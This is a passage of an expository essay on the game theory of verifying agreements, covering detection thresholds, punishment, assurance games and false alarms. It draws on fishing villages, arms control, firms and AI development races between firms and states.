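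Delays raise a further problem when neither party knows what the other has seen. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) gives the example of two friends who live far apart and send each other gifts by post. A missing parcel may only be late, but the postmark on one that arrives shows which round it belongs to. Suppose news is never more than two rounds late. The friends can then treat their relationship as three separate agreements, one covering rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, another covering rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the last covering rounds 3, 6, 9 and so on. All the news from one round of an agreement arrives before its next round, so each agreement works as if there were no delay. But its rounds are three times as far apart, so its discount factor is δ³. With g = 1, the friends need δ³ to be at least 0.5, so δ must be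 at least 0.79 instead of 0.5.

The same method works with no upper limit on the delay, provided the friends space the rounds far enough apart that news rarely takes longer than the gap between them. For two players, Fudenberg and colleagues prove a folk theorem that allows some news never to arrive, as long as this is unlikely enough and the news that does arrive is almost always accurate. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the folk theorem to groups in which the delay is fixed but differs between pairs of players. Enough patience can therefore overcome any finite delay, but it can't make up for news that will probably never come, because a player whose partner is unlikely ever to learn anything has little reason to consider later rounds.

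### Can heavier punishment replace detection?

Let D be what a party loses from the next round on if the other side catches it. The general condition for deterrence is

p × δ × D ≥ g.

Doubling D halves the detection probability the agreement needs. Under the grim trigger with δ = 0.9, D is 10. If the villages punish a breach with only five rounds of mutual breach before resuming cooperation, D falls to about 4.1, and with g = 1 the threshold rises from 11% to 27%. Two rounds of punishment raise it to 58%. One round isn't enough even if detection is certain, because a loss of 1 next round is equivalent to a loss of only 0.9 today, which is less than g. As long as there are no false alarms, the villages lose nothing by threatening the longest punishment, since they never have to carry it out.

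But they can't raise D indefinitely. A village can guarantee itself at least 0 a round by breaching, so no punishment within the game is worse than permanent mutual breach. The 11% threshold is therefore a minimum unless the villages put something else at stake. If each also stood to lose a deposit worth 10, the threshold would fall to 5.6%, but someone would have to hold the deposits and decide when to confiscate them. Firms can sometimes punish each other more harshly, since a price war can push profits below their normal competitive level. Ivaldi and colleagues cite a case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one rival's ships.

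### What happens after detection?

The formula assumes that a detected breach will certainly be punished. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this assumption was the weak point of arms control. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He took up the same problem in "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*.

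In the model, p is the chance that the other side both notices a breach and answers it. If inspectors catch 90% of breaches but their government responds to only one in ten of those, p is 9%, which is too low when g = 1 and δ = 0.9. Catching only 20% would be enough if the government always responded. Wolitzky gets the same expression, g(1 − δ)/δ, in a model where players see every breach but punish only some of them. The expression is the same because a party's incentive to breach depends on how likely punishment is, whatever the reason it might not come.

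*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) describes Iklé's distinction between two kinds of military response to cheating. Restorative measures bring back the pre-agreement military situation. Iklé doubted that they would deter much, because a cheat gains if it escapes detection and is no worse off than before if it is caught ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). Punitive measures go further, for example by building up forces to a level that leaves the cheat weaker than before.

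The grim trigger is itself restorative, since it returns both parties to the 0 they would get without an agreement. It works in the model because cooperation is worth 1 a round to each of them. Iklé's objection applies to a state that values the agreement much less. If cooperation were worth only 0.1 a round and a breach still brought an extra 1, the future cooperation lost by breaching would be worth only 0.9 today, so even certain detection wouldn't deter the breach.

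Punitive measures deter more, but they also burden the injured state. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice", because the state must spend more on defence and also risk a faster arms race. He expected many governments to hesitate, because they may not want to endanger other policies over a past violation and because public outrage fades quickly. Roberts adds that a violation may threaten only a few of a treaty's members, and the rest may see little reason to help respond. This problem became more important as treaties gained members. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's.

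### Why forgive, and how to stop it

Even a party that is willing to punish may be talked out of it. Farrell and Maskin (1989) point out in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that permanent mutual breach hurts the innocent party as well as the guilty one. After a breach, either party could suggest that they overlook it and resume cooperating, which would leave both better off. If they believed cooperation was possible before the breach, it is hard to see why they should stop believing it now. But if both expect forgiveness, the threat of permanent breach is not credible, and neither has a reason to comply.

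Farrell and Maskin therefore look for agreements that are renegotiation-proof. Under the weaker of their two definitions, an agreement must never lead the players to a point where both would prefer to switch to another part of it. The grim trigger fails this test because, after a breach, both players would rather return to cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim can punish the offender in a way that it has no reason to cut short. The offender complies for a fixed number of rounds while the victim breaches, and then both return to complying. With g and ℓ both equal to 1, the victim gets 2 a round during the punishment instead of 1, while the offender loses 1 a round. If the offender refuses, the punishment starts again. At δ = 0.9, the offender will accept up to six such rounds to regain full cooperation. Six rounds reduce its total discounted payoff to about 0.6, compared with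 10 under continued cooperation. To deter a breach, the other side then needs to catch about 12% of breaches, slightly more than the 11% needed under the grim trigger.

Farrell and Maskin assume that the players see every move, but a village that overfished at night could also pretend to be serving its punishment. So the penalty needs to be something the victim can check, such as handing over part of the catch.

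In some other games, the possibility of forgiveness rules out agreements that would otherwise work. Farrell and Maskin find that two firms that sell the same product and compete on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least about 32% of it. But *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models offers to drop a punishment and shows that later play can deter them by harming the player who makes the offer and rewarding the one who refuses it. How much renegotiation weakens an agreement therefore depends on what the parties expect to happen after such an offer.

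### Breaches that leave no one able to respond

Some breaches give the cheater so much that no later response matters. A secret weapons programme might give a state a decisive advantage, or let it destroy the forces that would have retaliated. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a Cold War analysis of nuclear strategy, questioned whether two states deter each other simply because both can deliver nuclear weapons, since a state that can strike in peacetime may be unable to strike back after an attack.

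Suppose a state that completes its secret programme gets w in every later round, where w is more than 1, and a state caught in time gets 0. Leaving aside what it gains or spends while the programme is under way, complying is at least as good when

(1 − p) × w ≤ 1, or p ≥ 1 − 1/w.

If success is worth twice as much as cooperation, the other side must catch half of all attempts. If it is worth ten times as much, the other side must catch 90%. The condition no longer depends on the discount factor, because patience raises the value of a lasting advantage and of lasting cooperation in the same proportion. Only detection before the programme is finished counts towards p, so inspectors who are certain to find the weapon a month after it is ready do not deter an attempt. The time left to respond matters for the same reason in proposals for a pause in AI development.

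## When is it prudent to break an agreement out of fear?

A party that fears the other side is cheating needs evidence about what the other side is doing. Heavier penalties for the fearful party's own breaches don't provide that reassurance.

### The assurance game

Game theorists model this fear with the assurance game, or stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters surround a stag, and all will eat well if everyone stays in place. A hunter who runs after a passing rabbit gets a smaller meal, and the stag escapes. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses the story to describe states that would all rather disarm but fear being the only one to do so.

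Suppose East and West have agreed not to build a weapon, and each gets these payoffs:

| | Other state complies | Other state breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 3 | 0 |
| **Breach** | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by cheating a partner that complies. Here it loses, because 3 is more than 2. Mutual compliance is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round. But so is mutual breach, since a state that expects the other to breach gets 1 by breaching and 0 by complying. If q is the probability that the other state complies, the expected payoffs are:

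comply: 3q

breach: 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

Complying is at least as good when q is at least 1/2.

Now suppose that a state that complies alone is open to attack, so its payoff is −6 instead of 0. Complying is then worth 3q − 6(1 − q) = 9q − 6, which is at least as good as breaching only if q is at least 7/8. A state that is 80% sure the other will comply gets 1.2 on average by complying and 1.8 by breaching, so it should breach, even though it would prefer that both comply and thinks the other probably will.

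In general, the required probability is

loss/(loss + gain),

where the loss is how much worse it is to comply alone than for both to breach, and the gain is how much better it is for both to comply than to breach alone. In the first version both are 1. In the second, the loss is 7 and the gain is still 1. Jervis makes the same point about the hunters. A hunter who will starve without food that day is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

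When the required probability is above 1/2, game theorists say that mutual breach risk-dominates mutual compliance. A state that had no idea what the other would do, and gave each choice even odds, would breach. There is an old dispute about whether people choose the equilibrium with higher payoffs or the less risky one. John Harsanyi, who developed the idea of risk dominance with Reinhard Selten, at first used both criteria. Charness quotes a later article in which Harsanyi said that Aumann's argument about promises had persuaded him to use risk dominance alone.

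Charness's own experiment used games with required probabilities of 2/3, 5/6 and 7/8. When players couldn't send messages, they cooperated 40%, 35% and 29% of the time. Each rate was well below the required probability, so the players who played safe were right to do so. The share of pairs in which both players cooperated also fell, from between 25% and 35% in the early rounds to about 10% later.

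### How much can an inspection reassure?

Take the version in which a side that complies alone gets −6, and suppose East thinks there is a 25% chance that West is secretly breaching. East will comply only if it can lower that estimate to 12.5%. Before deciding, it inspects West. The inspection catches a breach with probability h, the hit rate, and never raises a false alarm.

Imagine 100 such situations. West complies in 75 of them, and every inspection comes back clean. West breaches in the other 25, and 25(1 − h) of those inspections also come back clean. After a clean inspection, the probability that West is complying is therefore

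75/(75 + 25(1 − h)).

This is at least 7/8 when h is at least 4/7, or about 57%. An inspection that catches half of all breaches isn't enough, because a clean result still leaves a 14% chance that West is breaching. One that catches 60% lowers the chance to just under 12%, so East complies.

The table gives the lowest hit rate that would reassure East, for different levels of initial suspicion.

| East's initial estimate that West is breaching | If complying alone pays 0 | If complying alone pays −6 |
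|---|---|---|
| 10% | No inspection needed | No inspection needed |
| 25% | No inspection needed | 57% |
| 50% | No inspection needed | 86% |
| 75% | 67% | 95% |
| 90% | 89% | 98% |

Several weak inspections can replace a strong one. Two that each catch 35% of breaches will together catch about 58% if they fail independently. If West hides its weapons in a cave where neither inspection can detect them, the second adds nothing. The table also holds East's initial suspicion fixed, although better inspections would give West less reason to cheat.

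This is assurance detection, and the amount a party needs has little to do with the amount needed for deterrence. The amount that deters West depends on West's temptation and patience, while the amount that reassures East depends on East's suspicions and on what East would lose by complying alone. With the villages' payoffs from the last section, an 11% chance of being caught was enough to deter cheating. If West is in that position, an inspection system that catches 30% of breaches will deter it, but a clean result from the same system won't reassure East if it needs 57%.

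East would have nothing to fear if it knew that West was deterred from cheating and that West trusted East. In practice, East can't see West's payoffs. West may be less patient than it looks, or have a new government, or be building the weapon because it is afraid of East. To keep a party in the agreement when it is both tempted to cheat and afraid that the other side will, each side must be likely enough to catch the other.

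The two kinds also differ in secrecy and timing. A satellite that West doesn't know about can reassure East, but it can't deter West. Detection that comes after several rounds can still deter a patient cheat, but it reassures a frightened party only if that party can survive until then.

The villages on the lake show how much this delay matters. Take the earlier choice between the grim trigger and permanent cheating, with g and ℓ both at 1 and δ at 0.9. Two trusting villages get 10 each, while a cheat gets 2 from a trusting village and 0 from another cheat. If L is the total that a trusting village loses to a permanent cheat before it notices, trusting is worthwhile when

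10q − (1 − q)L ≥ 2q, or q ≥ L/(L + 8).

A village that notices cheating after one round loses 1, so it needs only an 11% chance that the other is honest for keeping the agreement to be prudent. If it takes five rounds to notice, it loses about 4.1 and needs a 34% chance. If it never notices, it loses 10 and needs a 56% chance. Quick detection therefore reduces what a village risks by giving the other side a chance. Jervis recommends dividing one large transaction into many small ones for the same reason: each side can check what the other did before risking more.

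### How one side's fear feeds the other's

East's suspicion, treated so far as a fixed number, depends partly on what East thinks West suspects. Jervis observes that a hunter who says aloud that the others might leave makes them fear that he will leave. They then become more likely to leave themselves, which makes his suspicion more reasonable.

States face an added problem, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the dilemma as the rational basis for Jervis's "spiral model", in which states that want only security drive one another into competition.

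Governments can also fail to notice that mutual restraint is possible. Jervis cites a British army memo from 1903 about whether to extend a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both built, but left out the case in which neither did. It concluded that Britain should build.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how this kind of fear can lead two states to arm even when both would prefer that neither did. The states decide at the same time whether to arm, and neither knows the other's exact preferences. Nearly every possible type of state prefers that neither arm, but would arm if it expected the other to. There is a small chance that a state is a type that always arms. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is one in which both states are certain to arm.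 In a 2001 working paper on the same model, they call this a multiplier effect.

A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose East could be facing any of these kinds of state, and West thinks the same about East:

| Share of states | Complies only if the chance that the other complies is at least |
|---|---|
| 5% | Never complies |
| 10% | 96% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 35% | 50% |

Because 5% of states always arm, the chance of compliance is at most 95%. That is too low for the second group, so it arms too, and the chance falls to 85%. The third group then arms, which lowers it to 65%, and the fourth group arms, which lowers it to 35%. The last group would have complied at even odds, but now it also arms. Without the first 5%, everyone could have complied. The chain continues only if enough states are nervous at every step. If the second group needed only a 90% chance of compliance,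 the chain would never start.

According to *Arms Races and Negotiations*, exchanging messages first can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero if states committed to arming are rare enough. This is more hopeful than Aumann's argument, but it doesn't hold in every equilibrium, because the states could still ignore each other's messages.

Costly signals may be more convincing. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy parties can use them to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy parties to take risks for mutual cooperation. A gesture has to be risky enough to deter a state that plans to cheat, but acceptable to one that doesn't. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of a government that stations troops on an ally's troubled frontier. Because the troops act as hostages, the government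 would lose more by abandoning the ally, which gives the ally less reason to defect out of fear. But the government also becomes more vulnerable to the ally.

A state can also make itself harder to hurt. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by then, so it reacted to every disturbance. A state that can survive being cheated for a while can wait to see what others do before choosing its own move. But a state so safe that it has no need of cooperation could exploit the others freely.

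Leaders who understand the security dilemma may mistake aggression for fear. Jervis thinks British leaders did this in the 1930s when, believing that mutual fear had helped to cause the First World War, they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances. The mistake is dangerous because concessions that can calm a frightened state encourage an aggressive one.

### A race that both sides would rather stop

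In the examples so far, each side chooses and then waits to see what happens, but in a technology race a party can stop at any time, and its rival finds out later. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms in this position. Remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 prompted the paper. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, said there that they would favour a pause or slowdown if their competitors joined in. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

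In the model, each firm develops its technology at a steady speed until it stops, after which it can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears, and they keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't go past the level at which a firm would want to stop if its rival stayed there too. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see it stop and will also prefer to stop.

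Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, the firm that stopped falls behind, and its rival's work still risks disaster. The rival, having heard nothing, can't tell whether the first firm is still racing or has stopped and the news is late.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which racing has already become too dangerous to be worthwhile for either firm if the other would stop. Profits grow at a rate of 0.5 from a firm's own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 from its rival's. The disaster rate is 1, so disaster strikes after one unit of time on average, and the discount rate is 0.1. Measured in multiples of current profit, their formulas give these values:

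both stop now: 10

both race forever: 1.18

stop alone, and the rival never finds out: 0.74

Stopping first beats racing forever only if news travels faster than

(0.1 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15,

which means an average delay of less than 15 units of time. This is surprisingly slow for a race that would end in disaster after one unit on average. At the threshold, the rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of hearing the news before the disaster. The gamble is still worthwhile because racing is worth so little and a joint stop so much. More dangerous technology lowers the threshold, while impatience and larger gains from progress raise it.

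If news travels more slowly than this, racing forever is self-enforcing. Each firm keeps going because the other does, and disaster is certain. Both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium. If news travels faster, every equilibrium in this example ends the race in finite time. Each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so both may keep racing for a while. Fast news keeps this wait short, because the second firm to stop gains only a brief lead.

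### Why faster detection can prevent an early stop

These results assume that each firm knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, whatever it learns. They define trust as the probability that the rival is rational.

Rational firms can end the race in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears. Each way needs a minimum level of trust. When stopping together needs less trust than stopping first, there are three zones:

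- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- With medium trust, rational firms can stop together immediately, but they can also race forever.
- With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race on. The probability that two rational firms race forever is then limited, and it shrinks quickly as trust rises. At twice the minimum odds of rationality, it is at most one in four.

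Faster detection makes it more attractive to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it more tempting to cheat on an agreed stopping time by racing until the rival is confirmed to have stopped. Waiting for confirmation protects a firm from stopping alone, and faster detection shortens the dangerous race that continues while it waits. When both firms reason like this, neither stops, because each is waiting for confirmation that the other has.

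Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with odds of rationality of 0.09, a trust level of about 8%. The table applies their formulas to three detection speeds.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result when trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 7.3% | 25.9% | Stopping together is possible, but so is racing forever |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Both always race |
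| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | Stopping first can pay |

With an average delay of 3.3, a firm that waits for confirmation loses 5.56 if its rival is rational and gains 0.44 if its rival is crazy. Weighted by the probability of each type of rival, the loss is 0.46 and the gain is 0.40, so the firm stops on time. When the average delay falls to 1, the loss from waiting drops to 3.13, or 0.26 after weighting. The weighted gain is still 0.40, so the firm waits.

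At this level of trust, the joint stop breaks down when the average delay falls below about 2.3, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56. Faster detection makes things worse if it leaves the delay between those figures. If trust is below about 5%, no detection speed helps, because a rival would be too unlikely to respond even if it learned of the stop immediately.

The parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real industry. The results also depend heavily on some of the assumptions. If firms could restart, the threat of resuming the race might let them stop earlier. If the danger remained after everyone stopped, a higher level of risk could prolong the race, because firms would have less of a future to protect. Fudenberg and Koh also suspect that if the second firm's work added to the danger, a firm that stopped first might encourage its rival to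 continue, because racing would then be safer.

### Does verification have to be perfect?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States and China are in an assurance game over artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race assume, then a race could provoke a war, lead to a loss of control over the AI, or destroy democracy in the winning state. Both states should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and each would break an agreement only if the chance that the other was complying fell below some critical level. This level is always below 100%, and it falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with a race. They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect".

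In their example, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. The printed table gives the 2 to the state that shows restraint, but their argument only works if it goes to the state that races. With that correction, a state that shows restraint instead of racing loses 1 if the other races and gains 8 if the other complies, so restraint is the better choice when the chance that the other is complying is above one in nine. Most states would then need no inspection.

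This figure is low because showing restraint alone is assumed to be only slightly worse than a race. Yet Katzke and Futerman also assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If restraint alone had a payoff of −90, a state would have to be 92% sure that the other would also show restraint. With an initial suspicion of 25%, a clean inspection would reassure it only if the hit rate was at least 74%. With an initial suspicion of 50%, the hit rate would have to be at least 91%.

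The best reply is that racing might be almost as bad as losing a race. If both would probably end in catastrophe, a state gives up little by holding back alone. This is why such low levels of trust can be enough in Fudenberg and Koh's example, where a firm that stops alone gets a payoff of 0.74 and one that races forever gets only 1.18. So the case for imperfect verification is strongest when governments believe a race would be disastrous even for the winner.

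Katzke and Futerman also suggest that states might need little verification if each could show that it was rational, since neither would then have a reason to defect. But mutual breach is also an equilibrium between rational states. To comply, each must believe that the other will too, and a small doubt can destroy that belief through Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier effect.

This may not be an assurance game at all. Oye cites a warning by the political scientist Harrison Wagner that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are often poor models of international conflicts, because the parties may have no common interest. Katzke and Futerman attribute part of the danger of losing control to competitive pressure. If one state stopped, the other could develop the technology more slowly and carefully, and might find the prize worth the remaining risk. It would then be tempted to cheat even if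 it fully trusted its rival. To hold, the agreement would need both reassurance and a high enough chance that the rival would catch cheating in time.

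## What do false alarms cost?

The detection thresholds derived so far assume that an alarm sounds only after a breach. Most real evidence is less reliable. A low fish count can result from poaching or from a cold spring, so villages that abandon their agreement over a low count may be punishing each other when nobody poached. But if they ignore low counts, poaching carries no penalty.

### One shared alarm

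Suppose the villages run one test at the end of each round and both see the result. If both complied, the test raises an alarm with probability f, the false-alarm rate. If one of them breached, the probability of an alarm is h, the hit rate. After an alarm, they hold a public lottery that ends the agreement for good with probability φ. Otherwise they carry on as if nothing had happened. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, calls this a tolerant grim trigger.

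Let V be the value of the agreement to a village that complies. It gets 1 now, and the agreement survives into the next round with probability 1 − fφ:

V = 1 + δ(1 − fφ)V

A village that breaches once gets more now, but the agreement is less likely to survive:

breach once: 1 + g + δ(1 − hφ)V

Complying is at least as good when

δφ(h − f)V ≥ g.

The left side is the extra risk of breakdown that a breach creates, multiplied by what a breakdown would cost.

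With g = 0.5, δ = 0.9, h = 0.9 and f = 0.05, V is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9, if every alarm ends the agreement (φ = 1). Perfect cooperation would be worth 10, so the villages keep only 69% of that value. A false alarm ends the agreement after 20 rounds on average. The threat deters cheating, since a breach gains 0.5 and loses about 5.3, but it is far harsher than it needs to be.

The mildest response that still deters makes the two sides of the condition equal:

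φ = g(1 − δ)/(δ(h − f − gf)) ≈ 0.067

Now only one alarm in fifteen ends the agreement, which lasts about 300 rounds on average. V rises to 9.7, or 97% of the value of perfect cooperation. Villages that don't want to use a lottery can instead suspend the agreement for one round after every alarm, which preserves about 96% of that value. Firms do something similar when they respond to weak prices with temporary price wars.

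The best value has a simple formula. When the condition holds exactly, δφV equals g/(h − f). Substituting this into the equation for V gives

average value per round = 1 − gf/(h − f).

The loss does not depend on the discount factor, because more patient villages need a smaller φ but lose more from each breakdown, and the two effects cancel. At δ = 0.99, φ falls to 0.006 and the villages still lose 2.9%. If they ended the agreement after every alarm, patience would make the loss much larger. At the same δ, they would keep only 17% of the value of cooperation, because most of what they care about would come after the first false alarm. Wolitzky shows that with this kind of evidence, no equilibrium in which both players always act alike does better than the tolerant grim trigger.

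Patience does affect whether the scheme can work at all. Since φ can't be more than 1, the villages need

h − (1 + g)f ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ.

With no false alarms, this is the earlier detection threshold. Each percentage point of false alarms raises the required hit rate by 1 + g points. If the hit rate h is no more than (1 + g) times the false-alarm rate f, no amount of patience can sustain the agreement. With g = 0.5, a test that raises an alarm in 40% of honest rounds and 60% of dishonest ones provides evidence of cheating but can't support the agreement.

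When the scheme works, neither village cheats, so every alarm is false. The villages still have to risk a breakdown after an alarm, because a village that expected to be excused would cheat. The temptation to forgive that Farrell and Maskin described must be especially strong here, since both villages know that neither has cheated.

### Which evidence should count?

The loss from false alarms, gf/(h − f), equals g/(h/f − 1). For a given g, it depends on how many times likelier an alarm is after a breach than without one, not on how many breaches the test catches. The table compares five tests, with g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

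| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Value kept if every alarm ends the agreement | Smallest φ that deters | Value kept with that φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 69% | 0.067 | 97.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 92% | 0.063 | 99.4% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 96% | 0.29 | 98.7% |
| 30% | 10% | 53% | 0.37 | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | Cheating pays | None | Cheating pays |

The test in the third row misses four breaches out of five, but villages using it lose less than half as much as they would with the test in the first row, because it so rarely gives a false alarm. Villages that can choose the alarm threshold should therefore ignore moderately low fish counts and respond firmly to very low ones. But the threshold can't be too low, because the alarm must still catch enough breaches to satisfy the condition on h and f. More patient villages can set it lower, so patience may let them use a better test, even though it doesn't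 reduce the loss from a given test.

The villages can calculate the smallest φ that deters cheating exactly only if they know each other's patience, δ. If δ were 0.85 instead of 0.9, the test in the first row would need a φ of 0.107, and the planned 0.067 would no longer deter cheating. A village with a δ of 0.9 would lose less than two percentage points by using 0.107 as a precaution.

### Making the suspect pay the other village

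A breakdown hurts both villages. If the evidence pointed to one of them, that village could compensate the other instead, so the penalty wouldn't destroy anything.

Say each village has its own alarm, which responds only to that village's conduct and has the same 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate. A village whose alarm sounds pays the other

g/(h − f) = 0.5/0.85 ≈ 0.59.

A village that cheats is 85 percentage points more likely to have to make this payment, which costs it 0.5 on average and cancels the gain from cheating. A slightly larger payment makes complying strictly better. An honest village pays an average of 0.029 a round because of false alarms, but it receives the same amount on average from its neighbour's false alarms. Under the breakdown scheme, this 0.029 was lost. A village that refused to pay would save 0.59 but end the agreement and lose future cooperation worth 9. Both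 villages therefore keep the full value of cooperation. Wolitzky uses the same construction.

The payment doesn't depend on δ, so the villages don't need to know each other's patience precisely. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies this kind of robustness by requiring the same strategies to remain an equilibrium for every sufficiently high discount factor. A folk theorem still holds when public evidence is noisy if each player's conduct produces its own independent signal, different actions by a player change that signal in distinguishable ways, and the players share a public lottery.

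In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved that patient players can cooperate without money, because better or worse treatment in later rounds can replace it. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies this theorem to firms that agree to tell each other about security breaches. A firm can save the cost of disclosure, L, by hiding an incident. An independent monitor publishes an imperfect assessment of each firm's honesty.

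In the two-firm example, if the monitor flags one firm and clears the other, the flagged firm's future payoff falls and the other's rises. When the two firms count equally, both changes have size L/(h − f) in the notation used here, the same formula as the villages' payment. If the monitor flags both firms, neither firm's future payoff changes. More accurate monitoring makes the changes smaller.

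Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's theorem extends the folk theorem from perfect observation to noisy public evidence. Its main condition, pairwise full rank, requires the evidence to distinguish deviations by different players. If two villages can each comply or breach, each possible result appears with some frequency when both comply, when only the first breaches, and when only the second breaches. The condition requires that none of these three sets of frequencies be a weighted combination of the other two. This is impossible with fewer than three possible results, so a single shared alarm, which has only two, can't meet the condition.

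Compensation doesn't work when the villages share one alarm. If the first village paid the second whenever the alarm sounded, the first would have a reason to comply, but the second would profit from setting off the alarm. The villages can therefore use only punishments that hurt both of them, and the loss from those punishments remains however patient the villages are.

Compensation without money usually lowers the players' total payoff, as when one village might have to hold back while the other overfishes. Patient players can make this waste very small. The shifts in future payoffs they need are of order 1 − δ in average value per round, because a small change that lasts for a long future can offset one round's temptation. If they aim for slightly less than full cooperation, they can make these shifts along a smooth curve of possible outcomes. A short step along the tangent to a curve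 ends up off the curve by only about the square of the step's length, so at δ = 0.99, steps of around 0.01 would waste something like 0.0001.

### Judging many rounds together

Even if the villages can't tell who cheated, they can reduce the damage from false alarms by collecting more evidence before they act. Wolitzky traces this approach, known as a review strategy, to a 1985 paper by Radner.

Suppose δ is 0.99 and the villages review the shared alarms over 100 rounds, ending the agreement if there are more than 12. Honest villages expect five alarms and exceed 12 in only about one review in 700, while a village that cheated in every round would cause about 90.

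But a generous limit leaves room for a little cheating. One breach halfway through makes failure only about 0.2 percentage points more likely. The future at stake is then worth about 60, so the cheater gains 0.5 and loses roughly 0.13 in expected future value. A lower limit would deter more of these small breaches, but honest parties would fail more reviews.

Withholding the evidence from the villages until the review can also help. Suppose they learn the results of the shared test only after every second round, and risk a breakdown only if both rounds produced alarms. Honest villages get two alarms in one of every 400 pairs of rounds on average, and a breach in one of the two rounds makes this 18 times as likely. The villages now lose value to false alarms once every two rounds instead of every round, and at δ = 0.99 they keep 98.5% of the value of cooperation instead of 97.1%.

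This scheme would fail if the villages saw the first result immediately. A village that knew the first round had produced no alarm could cheat safely in the second, because a double alarm would no longer be possible. The villages must also be patient. A double alarm is so rare that its penalty must be almost 12, and at δ = 0.9 the whole future is worth less than that.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compare three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and faster reporting of accumulated evidence. The three are equivalent when players observe everything perfectly. When evidence is noisy, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but the other two always harm it if the interest rate is already low. Late detection weakened deterrence in the earlier examples, but those had no false alarms. When evidence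 is noisy and players are patient, a delay can do more good than harm because it lets one penalty deter breaches in several rounds.

According to a 1992 theorem by Kandori that Wolitzky reviews, adding random noise to public signals never expands what players can achieve with strategies based on those signals, provided they have a lottery whose result they all see.

### When frequent news destroys cooperation

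The effect of shorter rounds depends on what kind of news the villages receive. If cheating causes sudden, visible incidents, short rounds do little harm. For example, poached nets might wash ashore at a rate of 0.9 a year when someone is cheating, and old nets at 0.05 a year when nobody is. Nets then wash up 18 times as often when someone is cheating, whether the villages check the beach every year or every day. With g = 0.5, the villages can keep about 97% of the value of cooperation even if the rounds are very short.

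Now suppose the villagers get good news, in the form of occasional sightings of a rare bird that depends on plentiful fish. They see it 12 times a year on average if both villages comply and 6 times if one cheats. Only a lack of sightings can count as an alarm. The table uses g = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9 a year, and assumes that villages can change their behavior only between reviews.

| Time between reviews | What counts as an alarm | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Value kept |
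|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | No sightings | 79% | 89% | Cheating pays |
| Month | No sightings | 37% | 61% | 23% |
| Quarter | No sightings | 5% | 22% | 86% |
| Half-year | No sightings | 0.25% | 5% | 97% |
| Year | Two sightings or fewer | 0.05% | 6% | 99.6% |

A week without a sighting is nearly as common when the villages are honest as when they cheat, so punishing the villages for it would mostly punish them for bad luck. They can't solve this by rewarding sightings, because they are already cooperating fully and have no better future to offer. Wolitzky shows that once the rounds are short enough, villages that always act alike can't cooperate at all in this case, however low the interest rate. Cooperation also fails when rounds are too long, because they exceed the limit on delay described earlier, which is about ten years with these payoffs.

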